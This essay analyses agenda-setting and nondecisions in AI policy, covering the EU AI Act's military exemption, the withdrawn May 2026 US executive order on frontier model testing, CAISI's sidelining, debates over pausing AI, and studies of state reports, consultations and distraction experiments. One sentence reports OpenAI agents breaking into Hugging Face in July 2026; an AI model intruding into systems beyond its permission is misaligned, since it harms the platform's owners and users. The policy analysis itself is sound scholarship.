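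The final EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as governments had wanted. The exemption applies regardless of who uses the system, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. The preamble justifies it on the grounds that the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state and that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. Opponents feared that a government could buy a surveillance system that the Act would otherwise restrict, then invoke national security to avoid the restriction.

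These are two exclusions. The institutions had rival texts on national security, and the Council prevailed over known opposition. That is the first face of power, even though it kept a subject out of the law. The exclusion of military systems is closer to a nondecision, because the Commission left them out at the start and neither of the other institutions proposed to include them. They stayed out mostly because of the treaty, a standing rule that made the question hard for anyone to raise in Brussels. Schattschneider would have called this the mobilization of bias.

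The question has come up elsewhere. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued rules for its own security agencies that, among other things, kept a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to bar the use of its models in autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on being allowed to use them for "any lawful purpose", and the Trump administration designated the company a supply chain risk. These cases show that governments can be made to confront the question, though neither involved a legislature.

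### From Mythos to a draft order

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic declined to release its model Mythos to the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic shared it with the US government and a few companies. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, cites press reports that the White House blocked Anthropic from adding more companies. The government was already deciding, without a written rule, who could use this model.

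Officials disagreed about what the rule should be. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested something like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Outside government, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed an open letter asking the president to have powerful models tested and approved before release. Kahn reports a poll, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, in which 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing before release and 87% favoured a power to block dangerous models.

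By the middle of May, the strongest option, mandatory testing, was already missing from the officials' draft. Developers could voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 90 days, and a clause stated that nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing.

This earlier exclusion meets all three rules. The EU's Act obliges developers of the most powerful models to test them, so mandatory testing was a real possibility. Bannon's letter and Hassett's remark show that there was demand for it. Wiles's rebuke is one visible part of the mechanism, and a source described another part in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). According to the source, David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, secured a voluntary framework when others were pushing for a mandatory one, and he pressed for the clause about licensing with Ryan Baasch, a deputy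 director at the National Economic Council.

### The calls to the president

On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

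Officials who drafted the order had briefed Sacks that week. He told them he could live with it but wanted a shorter period of access, according to *Silicon override* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post story. He began to raise objections on Wednesday night. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) quotes a senior White House official as saying that Sacks then called the president on Thursday morning "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it".

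Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating and that government reviews would slow them down and help China. Some officials thought that China could use the new models to attack the United States if nobody reviewed them first. Sacks also worried that reviews would delay minor updates. The drafters replied that 90 days was a maximum and that minor updates would not have to wait. He also feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory in practice or that a later president would abuse it. Officials answered that the order would not bind a later president. That is true but doesn't fully answer the objection, because a later president who wanted compulsory reviews would already have the staff and procedures for them.

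Elon Musk's and Mark Zuckerberg's roles are much less certain. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that they, like Sacks, spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. But Musk wrote that "the president only spoke to me after declining to sign" and that he still did not know what was in the order. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* reports that Meta likewise insisted Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after that decision.

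One source in *Silicon override* gives a sequence of events consistent with these denials. Trump decided to postpone the signing after talking to Sacks and other industry figures, spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg on Thursday afternoon, and then told his staff that the order could not move forward. If so, Musk and Zuckerberg could have affected how long the order stayed off the agenda, but not the cancellation itself. Both men had an interest in denying that they had stopped a security measure, but a newspaper headline that credits all three calls equally overstates the evidence.

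There are other explanations for the cancellation. Four people told Cai and colleagues that the delay was partly because some chief executives could not attend at short notice. One of Axios' sources thought the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation", and called the order "just something doomers wanted". If so, Sacks was lucky, in Dowding's sense, because he asked Trump for something Trump already wanted to do. But a last-minute objection explains the timing better, since Trump's dislike of regulation had not stopped his staff from sending the invitations on Wednesday and did not stop him from signing almost the same text twelve days later.

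Most of this account rests on anonymous sources. The officials who drafted the order had a reason to blame an outsider for its collapse, and the same person may have spoken to more than one newspaper. Frazier and Rozenshtein repeat the most striking quotations from Politico and Axios, so their article is not independent evidence. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* attributes the industry's success partly to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. The calls may have been only the last step in a campaign that was also under way inside the administration.

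### What changed by June

Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the order, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that their models were becoming more powerful and that it could not delay an order forever. Sacks joined a White House meeting by phone on Monday, June 1. Trump approved the order that night, satisfied that enough of the industry would accept 30 days, and signed it the next day.

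Gizmodo published the full May draft, so readers can compare it with the signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

| Provision on frontier models | May draft | June order |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government access before other trusted partners get the model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Mandatory licensing | The section does not authorise it | The same clause, word for word |
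| Who decides which models qualify | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after classified tests of cyber capabilities | The same |
| Commerce Department | Agencies consult the head of its standards institute | Agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, through the head of the institute |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Not named | Not named |

The only substantial difference is the period of access. Axios describes the cancelled version as having "stricter requirements", but the 90-day period is the only stricter requirement in the table. Sacks may well have won the voluntary framework and the clause on licensing, but he must have won them before the May draft, and therefore before the calls. The clause only stops officials from reading a licensing power into this section of the order. Congress or a later president could still create one.

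The limit fell from 90 days to 30, though industry officials had asked for 14. Sacks called the change a game changer because developers could now comply without delaying their releases. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it a very small concession. Sacks has a point about timing, since Frazier and Rozenshtein mention a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. But the 90-day and 30-day figures were both upper limits in a voluntary scheme.

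### A nondecision with a date

A researcher who suspects a nondecision normally has to infer what the proposal would have been, when it was stopped, who stopped it, and what would have happened otherwise. In the May 2026 case, all four are at least partly public. The leaked draft contained the proposal, the invitations showed when it was stopped, officials named Sacks as the person who stopped it, and the June order showed what the administration would do once his objection had been met.

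Debnam would say that Trump simply made a decision. The president had the order in front of him, disliked "certain aspects of it" and declined to sign. A researcher using Dahl's method could record that as a win for the order's opponents. This seems right about Trump's own act, but Sacks's call fits the definition of a nondecision better. Sacks acted privately, no longer held a White House post, and kept the order from reaching the signing that officials had spent weeks preparing.

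The call became visible mainly because it came so late. It embarrassed officials who had invited guests, and they talked to reporters. If Sacks had persuaded Trump two weeks earlier, there would have been no ceremony to cancel and perhaps no leak, and the order would have arrived in June with a 30-day period that nobody thought to question. Mandatory testing disappeared in roughly that way. It received far less attention, though for people who wanted oversight it was a much larger loss than 60 days of voluntary access. Anyone who collects examples of nondecisions from news reports will therefore find the late and clumsy ones, which are probably not the most important.

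### The missing testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department's unit for testing advanced models. It succeeded the American safety institute announced around the Bletchley Park summit. Neither version of the order gives CAISI a role, so the calls to Trump cannot explain its omission, although the order's critics often discuss the calls and the omission together.

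There is evidence of an earlier dispute over who should lead model testing. CAISI had announced new agreements to test companies' models. It was told to take the announcement down while the White House worked on the order, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a "knife fight" between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials close to the industry. Commerce wanted to keep its lead in testing. Some industry officials wanted the intelligence agencies to take over, according to Cai and colleagues, and the order let the NSA decide which models qualify.

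There was also a practical reason to prefer the NSA. The order responded to a model that was dangerous because it was good at hacking, and Kahn points out that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to classified information or the most advanced knowledge of cyberattacks. A White House spokesperson said the whole government was contributing to the president's AI agenda, and a Commerce Department spokesperson declined to answer questions about CAISI.

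CAISI's testing continued despite the omission. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements with CAISI, which is why CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the order as mostly extending existing practice to more agencies. But the order's test covers only cyber capabilities, whereas Biden's reporting rule had also covered dangers such as biological weapons. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that CAISI should lead evaluation and that Congress should define each agency's job by statute.

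The exclusion of the public may matter more. In June The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order (recounted in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, raised the reported pause in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

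The administration then agreed its voluntary framework with large companies but did not publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported on August 6 that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still secret on September 10. It remained so on October 13, when Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered.

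This kind of secrecy prevents some demands from being made. Critics could attack Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations as obsolete, too high or irrelevant because they could read it. Nobody outside the agreement can ask the government to lower a threshold they have never seen, while the companies that helped design the framework can object to any part of it. The case meets the three rules reasonably well. CAISI had published its findings before, a senator and a government department had wanted something different, and there was an instruction to stop. Only the evidence for the instruction depends on unnamed sources. There is an obvious reason to keep the details of a hacking test secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass it. The reason for keeping the list of trusted partners secret is less clear.

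### Why few advocates asked for a pause

Some people who feared catastrophe from AI say their own movement avoided the most direct response, which was to slow AI development. Katja Grace, who studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote in December 2022 that people worried about extinction had given surprisingly little thought to slowing AI down, and that many treated the idea as hopeless. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, alleged in 2023 that many effective altruism institutions did not want to fund public advocacy for a pause because it could jeopardise their influence with AI companies.

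If Elmore was right, this was anticipated reaction, and the funders resembled the Springdale school administrators who kept their complaints to themselves. Some policy proposals from that spring are consistent with the allegation. For example, Luke Muehlhauser's twelve policy ideas from April 2023 did not include a general pause, although the Future of Life Institute's letter had made one the best-known demand in AI policy a few weeks earlier.

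Thousands of people signed that letter, so the demand was not hidden and the movement as a whole did not suppress it. At most, some groups and funders with good access to companies and officials held back from making it.

The rival explanation is that they thought a pause was a bad idea. A pause in one country might give another the lead, and developers could keep accumulating chips during a pause and then advance suddenly when it ended. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote in October 2023 that the world would pause if it were up to him, but he was unsure whether a partial pause would help. He is married to Anthropic's president, so a critic might suspect him of protecting the company, but he stated his preference openly, which someone afraid of losing access would have had reason to avoid.

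His position shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. An advocate may favour a worldwide pause, expect governments to refuse it, and sincerely believe that the partial pause they might accept would do harm. That expectation then affects which policy the advocate supports, even though the advocate fears no punishment. This may still count as an anticipated reaction, but it is hard to call an ordinary judgement about what is achievable a case of domination.

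Private documents would be better evidence than public statements. Elmore's allegation would be hard to dispute if they showed that a foundation's staff wanted a pause but could not say so, or that the foundation rejected a grant because the applicant's campaign would annoy AI companies. The one private proposal from the period that has become public, an April 2023 email from Jeff Alstott, is weak evidence against the allegation because it recommended licensing rather than a pause. But Alstott had shared the proposal with congressional staff, so he had reason to be cautious even in private.

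A third possibility is that many people never seriously considered the question. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) describes colleagues in San Francisco's AI safety community whose discussions of competition between companies end with "well I guess we need more regulation". The author thinks they treat Washington as beyond their control and stop thinking there. They neglect the question rather than hold back from raising it, so this is not a nondecision.

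The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act brought before Congress a demand that many advocates had thought hopeless in 2022. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. According to Reason's "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal department for the subject. ethanelasky lists six other federal bills and drafts and considers only this one substantially more ambitious than the others.

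Lukes advises watching what people do when the pressure eases, and by 2026 it had eased considerably. Axios reported in June that OpenAI and Anthropic were talking about the possible benefits of slowing or pausing development, so an advocate who said the same risked much less. If fear of losing access had been the main obstacle, most safety groups should have united behind a pause by now. ethanelasky describes a continuing disagreement over "pause versus pace", with rival drafts from several advocacy groups. That favours the view that many of them had real doubts about a pause.

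The comparison is imperfect because the technology changed as much as the politics did. Someone could reasonably have opposed a pause in 2023 and supported one after Mythos, or after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The bill is also weak evidence of what Congress would accept, since any member can introduce one. By November, Casar was calling a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Casar may think the narrower ban is better policy, or may expect the full one to fail.

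## Comparisons of official agendas with the concerns others raise

The exclusions at Bletchley Park and in the White House became public because someone complained or leaked information. To find less visible exclusions, some researchers compare the concerns of a particular group, such as voters, experts or research paper authors, with the subjects that official documents discuss. A concern that the documents leave out is a gap, which might be a nondecision.

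The method takes few resources, anyone can repeat it, and it can reveal omissions that no journalist has heard about. But the result depends heavily on whose concerns the researcher lists.

### One set of documents, two gaps

Suppose the state that contains Alder Falls has published ten documents on AI. A researcher counts how many of them mention each of four subjects. The researcher then does the same for a collection of research papers on AI risk and for a survey in which residents ticked every subject that worried them.

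| Subject | State documents | Residents | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| Job losses | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| Data centres and electricity bills | 10% | 70% | 5% |
| AI escaping human control | 0% | 15% | 60% |

When the state's documents are compared with residents' worries, the biggest omission is electricity bills, with a gap of 60 points. Comparing the same documents with the research papers shows slightly too much attention to electricity bills, and the biggest omission becomes AI escaping human control, also by 60 points.

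The percentages also measure different things. A resident can tick a box with little thought, and a document counts equally whether it gives a subject one sentence or a chapter. The results depend on the categories too. If the researcher merged job losses and electricity bills into "economic effects", a document that mentioned only jobs would count as covering both, and the results would not show that it omitted electricity bills.

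### What state committees left out

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, made a comparison of this kind with real documents. They found that 31 American states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of these had published reports. The researchers recorded every risk that each report mentioned, however briefly. They then compared the results with the AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts more than 700 risks from 65 research documents into 24 categories. These are some of the results:

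| Risk | Research literature | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 51% | 50% |
| Increased inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Centralised power and unfairly shared benefits | 41% | 16% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
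| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | 48% | 0% |

With only 18 reports, a single report changes a percentage by more than five points, so the small differences mean little. The zero in the last row is unlikely to be an accident. If each report independently had a 48% chance of mentioning that risk, the chance of all 18 leaving it out would be 0.52 to the power of 18, or less than one in 100,000.

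The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. They chose literature that sets out to classify risks, while some of the state committees' reports were as short as five pages and many committees focused mainly on how their state could benefit from AI. These differences should make the state figures lower for almost every risk, which makes it more notable that the reports mentioned unequal performance much more often than the literature did.

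The first author had previously investigated whether software for allocating help to homeless people was fair, and the paper's discussion focuses on power, labour and the environment. Yet the largest difference in the results concerns AI with its own goals, the risk that AI safety advocates worry about most. This finding is more credible because a team looking for evidence that officials neglect social harms had no obvious reason to produce it.

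The broad categories almost completely hide the difference between the literature and the state reports, because a complaint about opaque software counts towards the same category as a discussion of runaway AI. That category, "AI system safety, failures, & limitations", appears in 75% of the documents in the literature and 61% of the state reports.

A different group of experts would also have found a different gap. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European policymakers, academics and other specialists over two rounds in mid-2024. Asked about risks to democratic societies, 55% were especially concerned about concentration of power, 46% about disinformation and 41% about algorithmic discrimination. Several said they worried more about near-term and medium-term risks than about extinction. By this standard, the main omission from the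 American reports would be concentrated power rather than runaway AI. But only about 22 people answered the question about democratic societies, and asking about democracy naturally brings political dangers to mind.

### African governments and longer-term risks

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of risk instead of starting from a list of people's concerns. "Proximate" risks come from existing systems and include disinformation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime. "Structural" risks take longer to develop and include concentrated power, weaker democratic oversight and advanced AI whose goals conflict with human welfare.

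They read 35 speeches, press releases and other statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They also read the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the African Union. They rated each strategy for its tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety and how specific its plans were.

Every strategy scored high on development. Only Nigeria's and Morocco's scored high on safety, while six, including Egypt's and Senegal's, scored low. When governments discussed safety, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs, and structural risks were largely absent.

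The ratings are judgements, and Iluobe and Selvan report no check of one reader's ratings against another's. Language barriers also kept some statements out of the sample. Their boundary between the two kinds of risk is sometimes unclear. They say structural risks get little attention, but also note that Kenya's strategy discusses "data colonialism" and the power of technology platforms. The type of document also affects the result, as Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety but its speeches scored low. "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI," its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026.

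Iluobe and Selvan are close to the advocates' side of the debate. They thank people at a 2026 effective altruism conference, and their title uses that movement's term for deciding which problems deserve the most resources. Still, their main finding resembles that of Migineishvili and colleagues, who come from a different research tradition. Some governments seem to neglect catastrophic risks.

### Reasons for leaving something out

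A subject may be neglected because it is a low priority. A government that cannot supply reliable electricity has good reasons not to assign its few experts to the goals of future AI systems. Iluobe and Selvan think this explains only part of what they found, because some of the risks are already present and others are building up now. They suggest that officials also find it easier to deal with privacy or disinformation, which have identifiable victims and fit existing laws. Only the third explanation involves someone exercising power over the agenda. Citing other research, Iluobe and Selvan add that large technology companies influence which issues governments treat as priorities.

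When one official body leaves out a subject, another may be dealing with it. For California, Migineishvili and colleagues coded a 2023 report on generative AI. The state's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025, both of which dealt with catastrophic risks from advanced models, so these risks were on California's agenda despite the gap in the committee's report. Other states may have assumed that weapons and rogue AI were matters for the federal government.

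Or the officials may not have known about the risk of extinction. Vermont published its report in 2020, more than three years before the debate over extinction became front-page news. Several committees had trouble defining AI at all, and Oregon's job was to settle terms for future legislation. A committee at that stage could easily miss a risk even if nobody had kept it off the agenda.

If the list of concerns compared with an official agenda comes from people who want action, a gap between the two can be evidence of a grievance, but it doesn't show how the concerns were left off the agenda. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outsiders who informed the state's committee came from industry and only three from civic groups, which suggests that the mix of people a committee hears from is one place to look for an explanation.

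### What happened to the public's comments

Public consultations look like a better test because the people with concerns send them directly to the officials. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, examined three:

| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models whose weights anyone can download | Safe and responsible AI | A national plan for ethical AI |
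| Comments received | 326 | 510, of which 447 were public | 73 |
| Comment period | About five weeks in 2024 | About nine weeks in 2023 | Nine days in 2024 |
| Largest group of respondents | Individuals, 74% | Individuals, 36% | Academics, 57.5% |

Aaronson and Moreno asked how each government had publicised its consultation, what background material it provided, who replied, and whether it showed that it had used the replies. They then placed each country on a standard scale of public participation. All three governments had informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but they did not consider any of the three "responsive". They did not code the comments by topic and look for the same topics in the final policies.

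Colombia is their most convincing case. Its science ministry published the final plan six days after the comment period ended, and the plan kept the draft's structure and content. The ministry told them that its staff had carefully analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones, but the plan did not identify any resulting changes.

Australia's rating seems harsh. It is the same as Colombia's, even though the Australian government held roundtables and a virtual town hall, published a response that matched concerns to measures, cited individual submissions, and set up a temporary expert group after people had asked for specialised oversight.

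Comparing the comments on a consultation with its final report can miss any concerns that the choice of questions excluded. In the American consultation, Biden's executive order had already determined the subject, and the agency in charge asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Somebody worried about biased hiring software had little reason to reply, so a researcher would probably not find that concern in the comments, even if the report matched them perfectly.

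It is also hard to tell from official documents whether a comment had any effect. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came without any change to the binding text. An agency may cite a comment only to protect itself in court. The paper also repeats the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match a group's preferences without that group having captured the regulator. An omission can likewise suit an industry that has not captured the regulator.

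Their own research covers 2,664 comments on 40 federal rules and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and legal sources. This is evidence against the theory that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material, though companies have other ways to do that. The sample represents organisations better than ordinary people because the researchers excluded 10,452 short submissions, about 80% of them from individuals.

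### Company influence in 100 news articles

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for mechanisms that might produce such gaps. They analysed news articles, whereas Wei and colleagues had interviewed policy experts about company influence. Birhane's team defined 27 mechanisms in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evading the law, and influence over public debate and knowledge. They found 249 instances in 100 articles.

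The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection that they and other experts had been sharing in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters stories. Moves between government and companies appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. People who collect articles about company influence will find more of it, so the Reuters sample is the better guide to ordinary news coverage. However, the researchers selected the Reuters headlines using a list of words that included the names of several large technology companies.

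Two members of the team read each article independently. They initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped labels they could not agree on. The figure of 249 counts the mentions in articles that remained after this discussion, not separate attempts to influence policy.

Some of the mechanisms also assume the industry influence that a sceptic would want proven. "Government adopting industry framing", for example, can apply to a minister who opposes regulation whether a company persuaded the minister or the minister already held that view. The study has no equivalent category for officials who adopt the framing of AI safety advocates or civil rights groups, so it cannot show who influenced officials most.

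Birhane and colleagues say their results do not show whether the mechanisms affected regulation. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, they add that they "cannot draw a causal relationship" between companies' attempts at capture and the disenfranchisement of citizens, although they think the attempts "hint at" it.

### Does catastrophe crowd out present harms?

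Many critics of AI safety advocates believe that the advocates cause gaps in official agendas. One version of this claim, published in Scientific American, accused company laboratories of using talk of "existential risk" to misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios. The critics argue that warnings of extinction lead politicians and reporters to spend their limited time on hypothetical future systems instead of biased software, surveillance or the treatment of workers. In this view, companies benefit because they can support rules for machines that do not exist yet while avoiding rules for the products they sell now.

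According to *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), a survey of the dispute, people who work on present harms complain that the other camp is better funded, better coordinated and better at placing sympathisers in influential jobs. Some in that camp deny any imbalance.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the claim as a formal argument. The first premise is that debate about existential risk has four effects: hype and investment increase, executives dominate policy discussions, companies steer those discussions towards the future, and politicians write laws for future systems. The second is that these effects distract from present harms.

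The paper finds no evidence that the debate increased investment. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have both attracted investors and caused alarm. More investment could also pay for work on both sets of problems. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is not neutral, but a critic would still have to answer the point about ChatGPT.

The argument also depends on official attention being scarce. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that institutions, like people, have finite attention. This is obviously true, but it does not show which subject loses attention when a new one arrives.

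Suppose a legislative committee holds 20 hearings a year, including four on AI, all about present harms. Its members then become interested in AI catastrophe. If they keep AI to four hearings and give two to catastrophe, present harms lose half their hearings. If they instead drop six hearings on broadband and postal services and hold ten on AI, five on each subject, present harms gain a hearing, although their share of the AI hearings falls from 100% to 50%. A critic could accurately cite the lower share while an advocate cited the higher count. Even the higher count would not show that interest in catastrophe took no hearings from present harms, because without that interest the committee might have held eight hearings on them.

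The reply to the crowding-out claim is that both sets of issues can gain attention together. Biden's executive order, for example, introduced reporting requirements for frontier models and also addressed discrimination, workers and privacy. Some funding rose too. In August 2023, after several months of headlines about extinction, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, more than its 2019, 2020 and 2021 grants to the group combined. However, foundations plan grants well in advance, so this mainly shows that funding did not suddenly collapse.

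The state reports count against the claim more directly. They mentioned discrimination, surveillance and worse jobs about as often as the research literature did. They neglected the environment and concentrated power, but they never mentioned runaway AI, so concern about it can hardly have crowded these subjects out. The African strategies similarly gave more attention to present harms than to longer-term ones.

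Birhane and colleagues point to a different cause of neglect. They grouped the arguments people used to justify company influence into 11 types. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation or is red tape. None of the types is about catastrophic risk. Such arguments would weaken rules on both biased software and frontier models.

Critics can fairly answer that these studies looked in the wrong places for harm that AI safety advocates might have done. The advocates concentrated on Washington, London and Brussels, rather than on bodies such as a committee in South Dakota or a ministry in Benin. Experiments can test the separate question of whether the advocates' warnings make the public less worried about present harms.

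The British institute's decision not to focus on bias is better evidence for the claim. But to show crowding out, a critic would have to show that the British regulators responsible for discrimination and employment lost staff or money as a result.

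## What experiments, polls and campaigns show about shaping public concern

Warnings about catastrophe might also make people less concerned about present harms. Someone who reads about extinction could stop worrying about biased software and so never ask the government to address it. That would be the third face of power, which prevents demands from arising by shaping what people believe and want. Researchers can test part of this by showing a message to some people and not to others.

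### What a message experiment can test

Suppose a researcher picks 200 of 400 Alder Falls residents at random, sends them a leaflet about dust, and then asks all 400 whether they want fewer trucks. Because the choice was random, the two groups should otherwise be much alike. If 60% of the people who got the leaflet want fewer trucks and only 45% of the others do, the leaflet probably caused the difference.

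The same experiment can't show whether the leaflet would get trucks onto the council's agenda, because there is only one council and nothing to compare it with. The researcher would need dozens of similar towns and would have to send leaflets to half of them. Someone could just about do this with American state legislatures, but not with the federal government, because there is only one.

Most message experiments also ask their questions within minutes of showing the message, whereas Lukes was interested in beliefs that form over years. Comparison groups are never really unexposed, either. By 2024 most people had already seen many headlines about AI, so an experiment could only measure the effect of a few more.

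### Five headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best direct test of the distraction claim. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice.

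Participants in the main groups read five headlines, each with a few lines of text. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

The existential headlines did slightly raise people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a 1-to-5 scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a 10-point scale in the third study, the increase of 0.31 was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

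If the distraction claim were right, the same headlines should have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms. The table shows how the headlines affected those ratings. The adjusted p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
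|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | February | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

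Six of the seven estimates are increases, including the only one that is clearly different from zero. The seventh, from the May study, is a fall of 0.42 points, about a twentieth of the scale's range. It narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and the larger June study found no similar fall.

The June study was not an exact repeat, though, because each participant rated all the statements about immediate harms, whereas in May each rated only one. Asking people about one present harm after another reminds them of those harms, which could undo any distraction the headlines caused. A better test of attention would be to ask people what worries them about AI without suggesting answers.

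Participants consistently thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two as roughly equal. This is odd if they took "existential" literally, and it suggests that the 10-point scales are fairly crude.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that talking about distant dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to current ones. This claim is more cautious than the article's title and fits the evidence better.

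The result also leaves governments out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that it counts against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but says it does not settle what happens to funding, expertise or regulators' attention. Someone filling in a survey can give every risk a high score, whereas a minister with two AI advisers has to choose what they work on. The paper cites a rival argument, by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

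### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

A few researchers have run experiments with politicians. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Some offices received a story about AI, others received expert information, and a control group received only information about the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they stressed technological competition or ethics.

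The researchers measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The difference between the two is too small to show that stories work better. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 control offices had responded, a 34% increase would mean between 13 and 14 responding. Emails that emphasized ethics did as well as those that emphasized competition.

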